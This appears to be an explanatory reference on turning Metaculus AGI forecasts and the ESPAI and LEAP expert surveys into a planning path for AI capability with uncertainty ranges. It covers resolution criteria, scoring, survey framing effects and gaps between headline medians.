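# Using Metaculus forecasts and expert surveys to estimate the path of AI progress and its uncertainty

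## What is being estimated, and from which sources

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to future AI capabilities. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, which is partly why published forecasts differ. The forecasts come largely from platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public enter probabilities on set questions, and from surveys in which a research group puts similar questions to people who work on AI.

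A ministry designing a ten-year training programme, or a university deciding which degrees to open, has to make assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and in 2036. It needs a central path, meaning a best estimate of capability for each year, and a range showing how far off that estimate could be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to build scenarios from forecasts and spend less effort debating precise probabilities. (Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked it, so it is better read as a summary of the debate than as new evidence.) The advice makes sense for disasters, where even an unlikely event can deserve a plan. But a planner who divides a budget among several scenarios has to weight them, and those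 weights are probabilities, even if they are rough.

### A curve instead of a year

Suppose a hypothetical group of forecasters estimates when a robot will first be able to clean any ordinary hotel room without help. Together they give a probability of 10% by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2042 and 90% by 2060. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that no robot ever manages it.

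Plotting these numbers against the years and joining the points gives a probability curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. This is a cumulative distribution, written F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date of the milestone. The curve never falls, because a milestone reached by one year has also been reached by every later year.

The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2034. The quartiles are the years in which it crosses 25% and 75%, here 2030 and 2042, and half of the probability lies between them. A tail is the low-probability stretch at either end of the range, such as the years after 2060, to which these forecasters assign 10%. Tails matter to planners out of proportion to their probability because they contain the damaging surprises.

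Two features of the example recur in real forecasts. First, the curve is lopsided, with the lower quartile four years before the median and the upper quartile eight years after it, because the event can't be forecast for a date already past but has no latest possible date. Second, the forecasters can't give an average date because their forecasts include the possibility of "never", which has no year to average. This is one reason most published figures are medians.

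For someone planning ten years ahead, the probability of an event by a given year is often more useful than the median date. A straight line between the 2034 and 2042 points gives a probability of about 56% for the hotel robot by the end of 2036.

In February 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038, and a 1.7% probability of dates after 2199. The median alone leaves out the one-in-four chance that forecasters gave to dates after April 2038.

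### Dates and levels

A headline year also conflates the date of a milestone, the level of capability at a given date, and the uncertainty of each. Planners have to keep these separate. Forecasters can fix the level and estimate the year (a date question, such as "when will a system do X?") or fix the year and estimate the level (a level question, such as "how much will the best system do by the end of 2031?"). They mostly publish dates, although planners mostly want levels.

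Let L(t) be the best level that any system has shown by time t, and let T(x) be the date when some system first reaches level x. If a capability is never lost once reached, then P(T(x) ≤ t) = P(L(t) ≥ x). For example, the chance that a milestone is reached by 2031 equals the chance that the level in 2031 is at or above that milestone. A consistent forecaster could therefore forecast either the date or the level.

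Uncertainty about the date and uncertainty about the level are harder to compare by eye, because the conversion between them depends on the speed of progress. If a capability doubles every year, an error of two years in the date amounts to a factor of four in the level. If it doubles every six months, the same error amounts to a factor of sixteen. Experts who agree on a date to within a couple of years may still disagree by a large factor about what systems will do in the year that the planner cares about.

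One recent survey includes both forms of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In the round of April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks. The research nonprofit METR measures this horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave 2030 as the median year for it to reach eight hours.

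For this reference, we calculated the doubling times those answers imply, assuming steady doubling between the points and reading each year as the end of that year. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours in December 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight hours at the end of 2030 implies a doubling only about every 39 months. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply about 20 months for the later period. Either the panelists expected a sharp slowdown after 2026 or many of them answered each question without looking at the other; the medians alone are not enough to tell which. METR's next measurement, published on May 8 while the survey was still open, was already three hours and six minutes. A planner who used only the survey's eight-hour date would unknowingly assume a slowdown.

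### An open platform and a survey of researchers

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) described Metaculus as a platform open to anyone. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the platform scores them once a question settles under its written conditions, the resolution criteria. It combines individual forecasts into one figure, the community prediction. Its question on the first general AI system, whose tests include robotics, had drawn about 1,900 forecasters by 2026.

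The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends to large numbers of researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest round had 1,580 respondents, as AI Impacts reports in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Unlike Metaculus forecasters, respondents answer only once per round, are not scored, and cannot update their answers in response to news.

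*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the strengths and weaknesses of published AI researchers and Metaculus users as forecasters. Researchers understand the technology, and a broad sample of them is less subject to self-selection than a group of enthusiasts, but publishing papers on a type of algorithm does not train anyone to forecast a whole field. Metaculus users have experience with forecasting and a good collective record on near-term political and economic events. But they seem unusually interested in AI, and skill at forecasting next year's events may not extend to novel events decades away. The two groups' weaknesses differ enough to make using both sources worthwhile, though neither group has shown that it can forecast a transformation of this size, because nobody has had the chance.

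### Fitting and calibration

In this report, "fitting" means choosing a curve's parameters so that the curve matches the forecasts. Economists and engineers often call this kind of adjustment "calibration", but we use that word as forecasters do, to mean how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

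*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who answered ESPAI in October 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers are two points on one probability curve, so a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit both exactly. Such a fit gives no evidence about whether events that AI researchers rate at 10% happen one time in ten.

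One missed date does not settle whether a forecaster is well calibrated. In 2023 The Decoder reported a community prediction of January 2026 for Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone. The question was still open after that date, and in the second half of 2026 Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027. A median is by definition a date with even odds of being too early, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of all such dates pass before the event. Only a large set of resolved questions can separate good calibration from luck, and a smooth curve on a chart can hide how few have resolved. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

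### Why judgement, when there are trend lines

Many trends in AI are measured and can be extended without expert judgment, but the results will be wrong if the trend changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) notes that extrapolations point to research-level performance across specialised scientific domains within a few years, and that such forecasts remain uncertain. It also describes abilities that improved suddenly. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though earlier growth in model size had not brought gradual improvement. Human forecasters may also miss such jumps, but they can allow for them by widening their probability distributions.

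A dispute from November 2026 concerns how much AI is speeding up development at the AI company Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company's pace of development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A forecaster can assign probabilities to both the old slope and the new one and revise them when more of the evidence comes out, whereas a mechanical extrapolation has to continue one or the other.

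Forecasters also have to weigh possible bottlenecks. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks the trend in time horizons would bring human-level performance near the early end of that range. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, for limits that AI's other current failings may be hiding, and for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also allows for AI systems that speed up AI research, which could make progress faster than the trend.

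Judgement cannot supply a mechanism for AI progress. Alexander concedes that some function turns research talent and computing power into progress, and that nobody knows how it behaves when talent is plentiful and computing power is scarce. His 2034 forecast therefore has no equation behind it, and neither it nor the Metaculus median could be used to calculate a new date if a government halved the supply of advanced chips. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a 20% chance of an event gives a decision-maker little idea of whether a particular policy would change that probability. To find out, the decision-maker needs a causal model or a new forecasting question about the policy's effect.

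AI systems could soon make these judgements instead of people. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Roughly a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). It remains unclear how far their skill carries over to less conventional questions, and a milestone decades away is very different from the questions on which they have done well.

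### How far apart the headline figures lie

The latest medians from the three sources span almost twenty years. The ESPAI figure comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey.

| Source of the figure | Milestone | When forecasters answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI question | First general AI system, with tests that include robotics | Second half of 2026 (exact day uncertain) | November 8, 2030 |
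| ESPAI, from Portfolio | HLMI | December 2024 (AI Impacts published in September 2026) | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 2050 |

The lower and upper quartiles were March 2028 and October 2036 on Metaculus, and 2039 and 2065 among the LEAP experts, so the two interquartile ranges do not overlap. A planner who took either range as the full uncertainty would exclude the other group's central estimate. Part of the gap exists because the milestones differ, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions when the definition is held fixed.

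The forecasts also change over time, so a median is of little use without its date. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded a Metaculus median of 2033 for the general AI question, more than two years later than the median in the table.

Turning such figures into a path takes several steps, and their order matters. The planner first reads the terms of the Metaculus questions, since a date means little without knowing what would count as reaching it, and then examines how AI Impacts worded its survey and combined the answers. The planner can then fit one probability curve and derive a path of capability levels from it, which requires further assumptions. Other surveys are added only after that, so that the effect of each is visible. Comparing past forecasts with events then shows how much wider the range should be. The finished estimate needs a date and a rule for revising it.

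## Choosing Metaculus questions and reading their terms

On a Metaculus date question, each user enters a whole probability distribution by using a slider to shape a bell curve over the possible dates. A user who thinks a milestone will come either very soon or after a long delay can add more curves, up to five in all, and give each a weight. The page shows the median and quartiles of the result, and users can switch to the cumulative version, a probability curve like the one for the hotel robot.

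The two date questions that matter most here are the weak AGI question, on the first "weakly general" system, and the harder general AI question. The weak AGI question's date scale ends in 2200, but users can also assign probability to later dates. In August 2025, they had assigned 2.3% to those dates. The question has no separate option for "never", so anyone who thinks the milestone may never be reached must include that probability in what they assign beyond 2200.

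### From individual forecasts to the community prediction

Metaculus describes the community prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to an older account of the formula, Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, gives each a weight proportional to e^√n, and combines the weighted distributions into one. If Metaculus still combines forecasts this way on date questions, the width of the published curve reflects disagreement between users as well as each user's own uncertainty.

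We applied that formula to the weak AGI question, assuming that Metaculus still uses it and that all of the roughly 1,800 forecasters have an active forecast. The newest 57 or so forecasts would carry half of the total weight, and the newest 190 or so would carry nine-tenths. The community prediction may therefore mostly reflect the views of the 200 or so people who forecast most recently. It can respond quickly to news, but it also depends on which people the news attracts.

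Metaculus also guards against stale forecasts by withdrawing them automatically unless the user reaffirms them. By default, it does this after 10% of a question's lifetime, or about five weeks for a question lasting a year. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020, and is due to close on January 1, 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. Under the default, a forecast made in late 2026 would stand until 2044, so the weighting is almost the only protection against stale forecasts on this question.

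The community prediction gives no extra weight to users with better records. Metaculus had another aggregate that did, called the Metaculus Prediction, but deprecated it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. This suggests that a planner loses little accuracy by using the community prediction.

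### Scoring forecasts that may not settle for decades

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all of the platform's scores are based on the logarithm of the probability p that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the basic score is ln p. For a date question, it is ln f(x), where f(x) is the height of the forecaster's distribution at x, the date the event happened. Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every distribution so that ruling out the right date doesn't produce an infinitely bad score.

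This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters score best on average by entering what they really believe. Metaculus gives the example of someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance. On its Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a uniform distribution, that person can expect +28 points for entering 80%, +21 for entering 90% and −34 for entering 99%. A separate Peer score compares each forecast with other users' forecasts.

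The platform then averages a user's score over the whole period the question was due to be open, with a score of zero for any time left after it settles. Without this rule, users could exploit questions that can only settle early as a "yes", such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030. They could enter a very high probability at first and lower it as the deadline approached.

On the AGI questions, the same rule removes nearly all of the reward. Suppose the weak AGI question resolves on September 3, 2027, its latest median. By our calculation, it will have been live for 7.6 of its 180 years, or about 4%. Metaculus caps the Baseline score on a date question at +183, so a user who held a perfect forecast from opening day would finish with about 8 points. A user who entered a perfect forecast on October 26, 2026, would finish with less than one.

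Metaculus users have no reason to misstate their beliefs about AGI dates, but the scores give them little reason to work hard on those forecasts. The scores also don't yet show who is good at forecasting AGI dates, and a user's results on questions that resolve sooner are only indirect evidence.

### What would settle the weak AGI question

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, and they go by the resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The background text on a question's page almost never counts, and the title counts even less. For example, an earlier version of the weak AGI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had a much more ambitious title but used much the same tests.

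In that version, a single unified software system has to meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recounts, a machine has to pass as human in a typewritten conversation. The Loebner Prize was a contest built on this idea.
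- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande dataset. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "the cup wouldn't fit in the box because it was too big", for example, "it" has to be the cup.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020. (The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and the 75th percentile was a score of 600 in 2016.) The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
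- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means the system is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. The condition is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs grouped under one name.

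Developers can satisfy the criteria with a direct demonstration or with a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets them. If people disagree, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three decide by majority vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

### What would settle the general AI question

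The general AI question also requires a single unified system, but the system must pass tests that "at least some humans" can complete, which is a higher bar than tasks that are easy for a typical graduate. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. Participants can exchange text, images and audio files during the test.

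The system also needs general robotic ability. Given suitable mechanical parts and instructions written for people, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. One successful demonstration is enough, according to the copy of the question that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026.

The other two criteria are written tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems with its first answer.

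### Which criteria current systems meet

Metaculus resolves each question as a whole, so the verdicts below on separate criteria are our own. "Not shown" means we know of no public demonstration under the stated conditions. A system might still be able to meet the criterion.

| Question | Criterion | Publicly met by a 2026 system? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Loebner-type Turing test | Not shown; the contest last ran in 2019 |
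| Weak AGI | 90% on Winograd schemas | Yes; language models had passed 90% on WinoGrande by 2022 |
| Weak AGI | SAT mathematics | Yes for the score, which models passed in 2023; unclear for the limit on training data |
| Weak AGI | Montezuma's Revenge | Not shown within 100 hours of play |
| Weak AGI | All four in one system | Not shown |
| General AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not shown |
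| General AI | Assembling the model car | Not shown |
| General AI | MMLU | Yes for the average, which leading models passed in 2024; unclear for every subject |
| General AI | APPS | Unclear; developers now seldom report results on it |
| General AI | All four in one system | Not shown |

Several of the gaps exist because nobody has a strong reason to run the test. An AI company gains little by testing its best model on a 1980s video game or an old set of programming problems. The Loebner contest no longer exists, although Metaculus's rules allow administrators to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. Administrators can also annul a question whose terms no longer fit events, in which case the forecasts are never scored against an outcome.

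The conditions attached to a test can be harder to satisfy than the test itself. Developers train large models on vast amounts of web text and rarely publish the details. That text very probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so a company might have to train a separate model just to show that it had kept within the limit.

Turing tests have a similar problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this test the hardest of the weak AGI criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can change their questions to exploit any weakness they find. They can also ask for something that a commercial chatbot's maker forbids and take a refusal as proof that they are talking to a machine. For a chatbot to pass, its developer would probably have to prepare a special version that poses as a person.

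A single system must also meet all the criteria. If one company's model passes the conversation test and another's explores all 24 rooms, neither has met them. The general AI question requires the system to control a robot as well, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics currently lags behind other AI capabilities. Software could therefore be doing most office work for years before anyone demonstrates a system that can assemble the model car.

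Most of these factors make the question resolve later than the underlying capability arrives. But the question can also resolve on a credible statement by the developers, which could bring the date forward, since a company could claim the milestone without running every test. A planner should therefore treat the median as a forecast of a public event, and expect the abilities that matter for jobs and courses to arrive on a somewhat different date.

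### Too strict and too lax

80,000 Hours considers the general AI criteria too strict because they include robotics, which a system doesn't need for remote work or for helping with research. It also considers them too lax because they include nothing about pursuing goals over long periods or producing new scientific insights, so a system could meet all of them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

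The weak AGI criteria are open to a similar complaint. The forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would …* gives the hypothetical example of fine-tuning one existing language model, such as GPT-5, on SAT problems, WinoGrande sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would handle all three and could talk about what it was doing, so it would count as unified. But training on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar tasks, so the result would be a system with three narrow skills. The post acknowledges that other people may read more into the question than its wording contains. This is itself a problem, because nobody knows how many forecasters are predicting when a system will pass the written tests and how many are predicting their own idea of AGI.

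The case for keeping flawed criteria is that they make forecasts comparable. If Metaculus rewrote the tests whenever opinions about intelligence changed, a shift in the median could reflect new evidence or just the new wording. Fixed criteria also allow comparison between groups. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of meeting the general AI definition by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, gave about 28% by 2030 for the same definition. The definition can't explain the wide gap between these forecasts, though different people made them in different years.

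We find this reply convincing but incomplete. Comparability makes the questions good for detecting changes of opinion, but it doesn't make the model car relevant to a ministry of education. The two AGI questions can supply dates for the path of AI progress, but the planner will have to judge separately what each milestone means for work.

### A rule for choosing three to five questions

For most planning purposes, four questions are enough: one near-term numerical question, two milestones of different difficulty, and one question about the gap between milestones. The numerical question resolves soon, so it provides an early check on the forecasters. The two milestones give two dated points on the path, and the gap question gives some idea of how fast forecasters expect progress to be in between. A fifth question can cover the planner's own subject if enough people have answered it.

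The figures below come from a copy of Metaculus's question list marked October 26, 2026, although a search listing dates the copy to July 26. ARC-AGI-2, in the first row, is a set of visual puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few examples.

| Purpose | Question | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term number | Highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 | 96.5 | 94.4 to 98.3 | 755 |
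| Easier milestone | Weak AGI question | September 3, 2027 | September 23, 2026, to November 1, 2029 | about 1,800 |
| Harder milestone | General AI question | November 8, 2030 | March 26, 2028, to October 2036 | about 1,900 |
| Gap | Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months | 357 |

Neither AGI question had resolved. The same list marks settled questions, such as whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, which resolved "no".

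If the October date is correct, the lower quartile of the weak AGI question was already more than a month in the past, so the community gave a 25% chance to dates before then. This can be reasonable because the question resolves to the date of the first public description, and administrators could still decide that a system announced earlier in the year had met the criteria. Some of that probability may also come from users who haven't updated their forecasts. A planner who doesn't expect a backdated ruling should remove the probability on past dates and rescale the rest before fitting a curve.

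The ARC-AGI-2 question fits the rule but has become a weak example of its kind. Forecasters expect a score near the maximum, with a median of 96.5 out of 100, so the result will show little about how much systems have improved. The question will settle soon, and the planner should then replace it with one whose scale leaves more room for progress.

Some useful questions have too few forecasters to be reliable. A ministry would want to know what share of Americans will be employed five years after AGI, for example. The Metaculus median is 39.7%, with quartiles of 17.7% and 55.6%, but it comes from only 28 forecasters. A few new forecasts could change it a lot, so it's better used to suggest a scenario than as an input to a calculation.

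The gap question needs care because it ends at superintelligence, not at the general AI milestone. Forecasters put superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, while the medians of the two AGI questions are about 38 months apart. Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median gives a superintelligence date around January 2030, about ten months before the median for general AI, which must be able to pass an exam and build a model car. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up this way, and far fewer people answered the gap question, so the order may be an artifact. It could also be a real prediction if forecasters expect robotics to delay general AI while software advances quickly.

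## Reading one expert survey of AI researchers

Metaculus gives its questions long resolution criteria because an administrator will eventually have to settle them. AI Impacts never has to settle the questions in ESPAI, so it defines terms in a few sentences and each researcher fills in the rest. The short definitions make the survey quick to read, but readers can easily misinterpret it. Changing only the wording of a question can move the headline date by decades, even when the same kind of people answer in the same month.

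### Who answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey went only to a random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17%, replied.

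According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers tested whether money would raise the response rate. They put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They sent at least four reminders for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk.

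Portfolio reports that, for the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, received 2,052 answers, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate over all addresses, including those that did not work, was 10%, down from 14% a year earlier in the 2023 survey. Removing people who were never eligible was correct, but they made up 23% of the answers received, which suggests that the address list was less accurate than its size implies.

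Researchers gave these answers in December 2024, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later. Citing the new date as researchers' current view overlooks how much has happened in AI since the survey.

### What each respondent saw

ESPAI has far too many questions to answer in 15 minutes, so each respondent gets a random selection. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI and a different 774 did on FAOL (full automation of labor). Because the questions were assigned randomly, each group is a fair sample of everyone who responded, but the respondents may not be representative of the field.

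A second random draw divided respondents into two equal groups. People in the fixed-probabilities framing estimated how many years would pass before HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. People in the fixed-years framing estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person kept one framing for the whole survey. For most other milestones, the longest period was 50 years. The HLMI question used 40 because of a mistake in an early round, which the organisers kept to keep the rounds comparable.

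Either way, each person supplies three points on a probability curve. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions of this type in 2023, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the years went on, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers, along with incomplete and non-numerical ones, but kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years. The exclusions they list come to about 7.6% of 17,793 answers, according to a calculation for this reference that assumes no answer appears under two headings.

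The organisers then fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The next section discusses them.

### The headline dates

The table shows the year in which the averaged curve reached 50% in each round. The last column is simple subtraction.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Years between them |
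|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Two entries have more than one published value. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's median date for FAOL as 2138 in one place and 2136 in another. They now give the 2022 survey's median for HLMI as 2060, because small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it by a year. A difference of a year or two between published ESPAI medians therefore means very little.

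The fall of about 13 years in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is much too large to explain that way. Nor was it caused by the four venues added in 2023, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same date as those who hadn't (a difference of about three months). After trimming extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), so researchers really had changed their minds. ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds, but we can't tell from the survey how much they were responding to what they learned from it and how much to the general excitement.

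The FAOL dates are less steady. The same test gives a fall of 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62 years, and the 2022 date is based on only 202 answers, so it would be unwise to theorize about why researchers became more cautious between 2016 and 2022.

The shape of the forecast also changed, which the medians don't show. In 2016 the averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. In 2023 the corresponding years were 2027 and 2047, so the gap shrank from 36 years to 20. The 50% date moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later. A planner with a ten-year horizon cares most about the early part of the forecast, and would have been misled by looking only at the median.

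### Why FAOL should not come later

In the survey, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when this is true of every occupation, and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when it is true of every task. Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

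If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, or in the earlier notation, F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t) for every year t. Respondents instead placed FAOL 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but two random samples of the same researchers should not differ by this much. The gap has appeared in all four rounds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

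Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discuss several possible causes, some of which can be checked against the survey's results.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question could allow for wars or bans that stop research. In the 2023 results, FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037, while HLMI had a chance of about 30% by the same year if its curve rises in a straight line between the two published points. If the condition were the only difference between the questions, the chance of FAOL by 2037 would be at least the chance of HLMI by 2037 multiplied by the chance that science had not been disrupted. The chance of no disruption could then be at most one in three,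 so respondents would have had to put the probability of a major disruption to science within 14 years at two-thirds or more. This calculation, made for this reference, doesn't rule out that they expected some disruption, but it makes the condition an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before reaching FAOL, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the job that is hardest to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. But question order can't fully explain the gap either, because the 2023 dates for surgeon and AI researcher were already later than the date for HLMI, and respondents gave those dates before being asked about the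 last occupation. The word "occupation" seems to lead respondents to give later dates by itself.

Respondents may picture physical work when they read about occupations and computer work when they read about tasks, but the jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated don't fit this explanation well. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers and the sciences second with 77, ahead of health care with 56. Some researchers may have named their own profession.

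Respondents may also have estimated when firms would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in the RAND review, writing that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", contrary to the question's wording. If reviewers working without hurry can misread the question, some respondents hurrying through a survey probably did too. This explanation looks the most plausible of the four, but only an experiment could confirm it. AI Impacts could, for example, give some respondents the FAOL question without the preceding occupations, and ask others directly about adoption.

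The survey also provides a third way to estimate the same date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and the organisers extrapolated linearly from that pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This slightly supports the HLMI date. But an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, and Grace and colleagues warn that no particular share of areas corresponds to HLMI.

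For planning, HLMI is the better starting point because its definition is simpler and fewer questions come before it. The FAOL date is still worth keeping because, if respondents were thinking of adoption, it is a rough forecast of when that will happen, which a labour ministry cares about even more than feasibility. If a decision makes sense under the HLMI curve but not under the FAOL curve, it depends on an ambiguity that the survey can't resolve.

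### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two framings should also give consistent answers, but they don't. Suppose a typical person in the fixed-probabilities group says HLMI has a 50% chance of existing in 20 years, and a typical person in the fixed-years group gives it a 50% chance within 40 years. Each answer is reasonable on its own. But if both people hold the same beliefs, the probability is 50% at both 20 and 40 years, which means HLMI has no chance of arriving in the two decades between, and hardly anyone believes that.

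In the published results for 2023, the averaged curve of the fixed-probabilities group (875 people) reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while that of the fixed-years group (837 people) reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The survey assigned people to the groups at random, so the form of the question must have produced nearly all of this 17-year gap. The gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

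One possible cause is the list of years. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as the reasonable range and spread the probability across it, while a respondent asked to name a year may start from a best guess and adjust too little. The survey offers no way to test this.

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say so in the preprint and give the two equal weight, which yields 24 years. (The figure is a little below the midpoint of 17 and 34 because they average the probabilities in each year, not the dates.) Equal weighting is a sensible convention when there is no evidence for either side, but the headline date of 2047 depends on it. Using only one of the framings would have given 2040 or 2057 from the same survey. Evidence may eventually come from the survey's narrower milestones, some of which have dates close enough to check.

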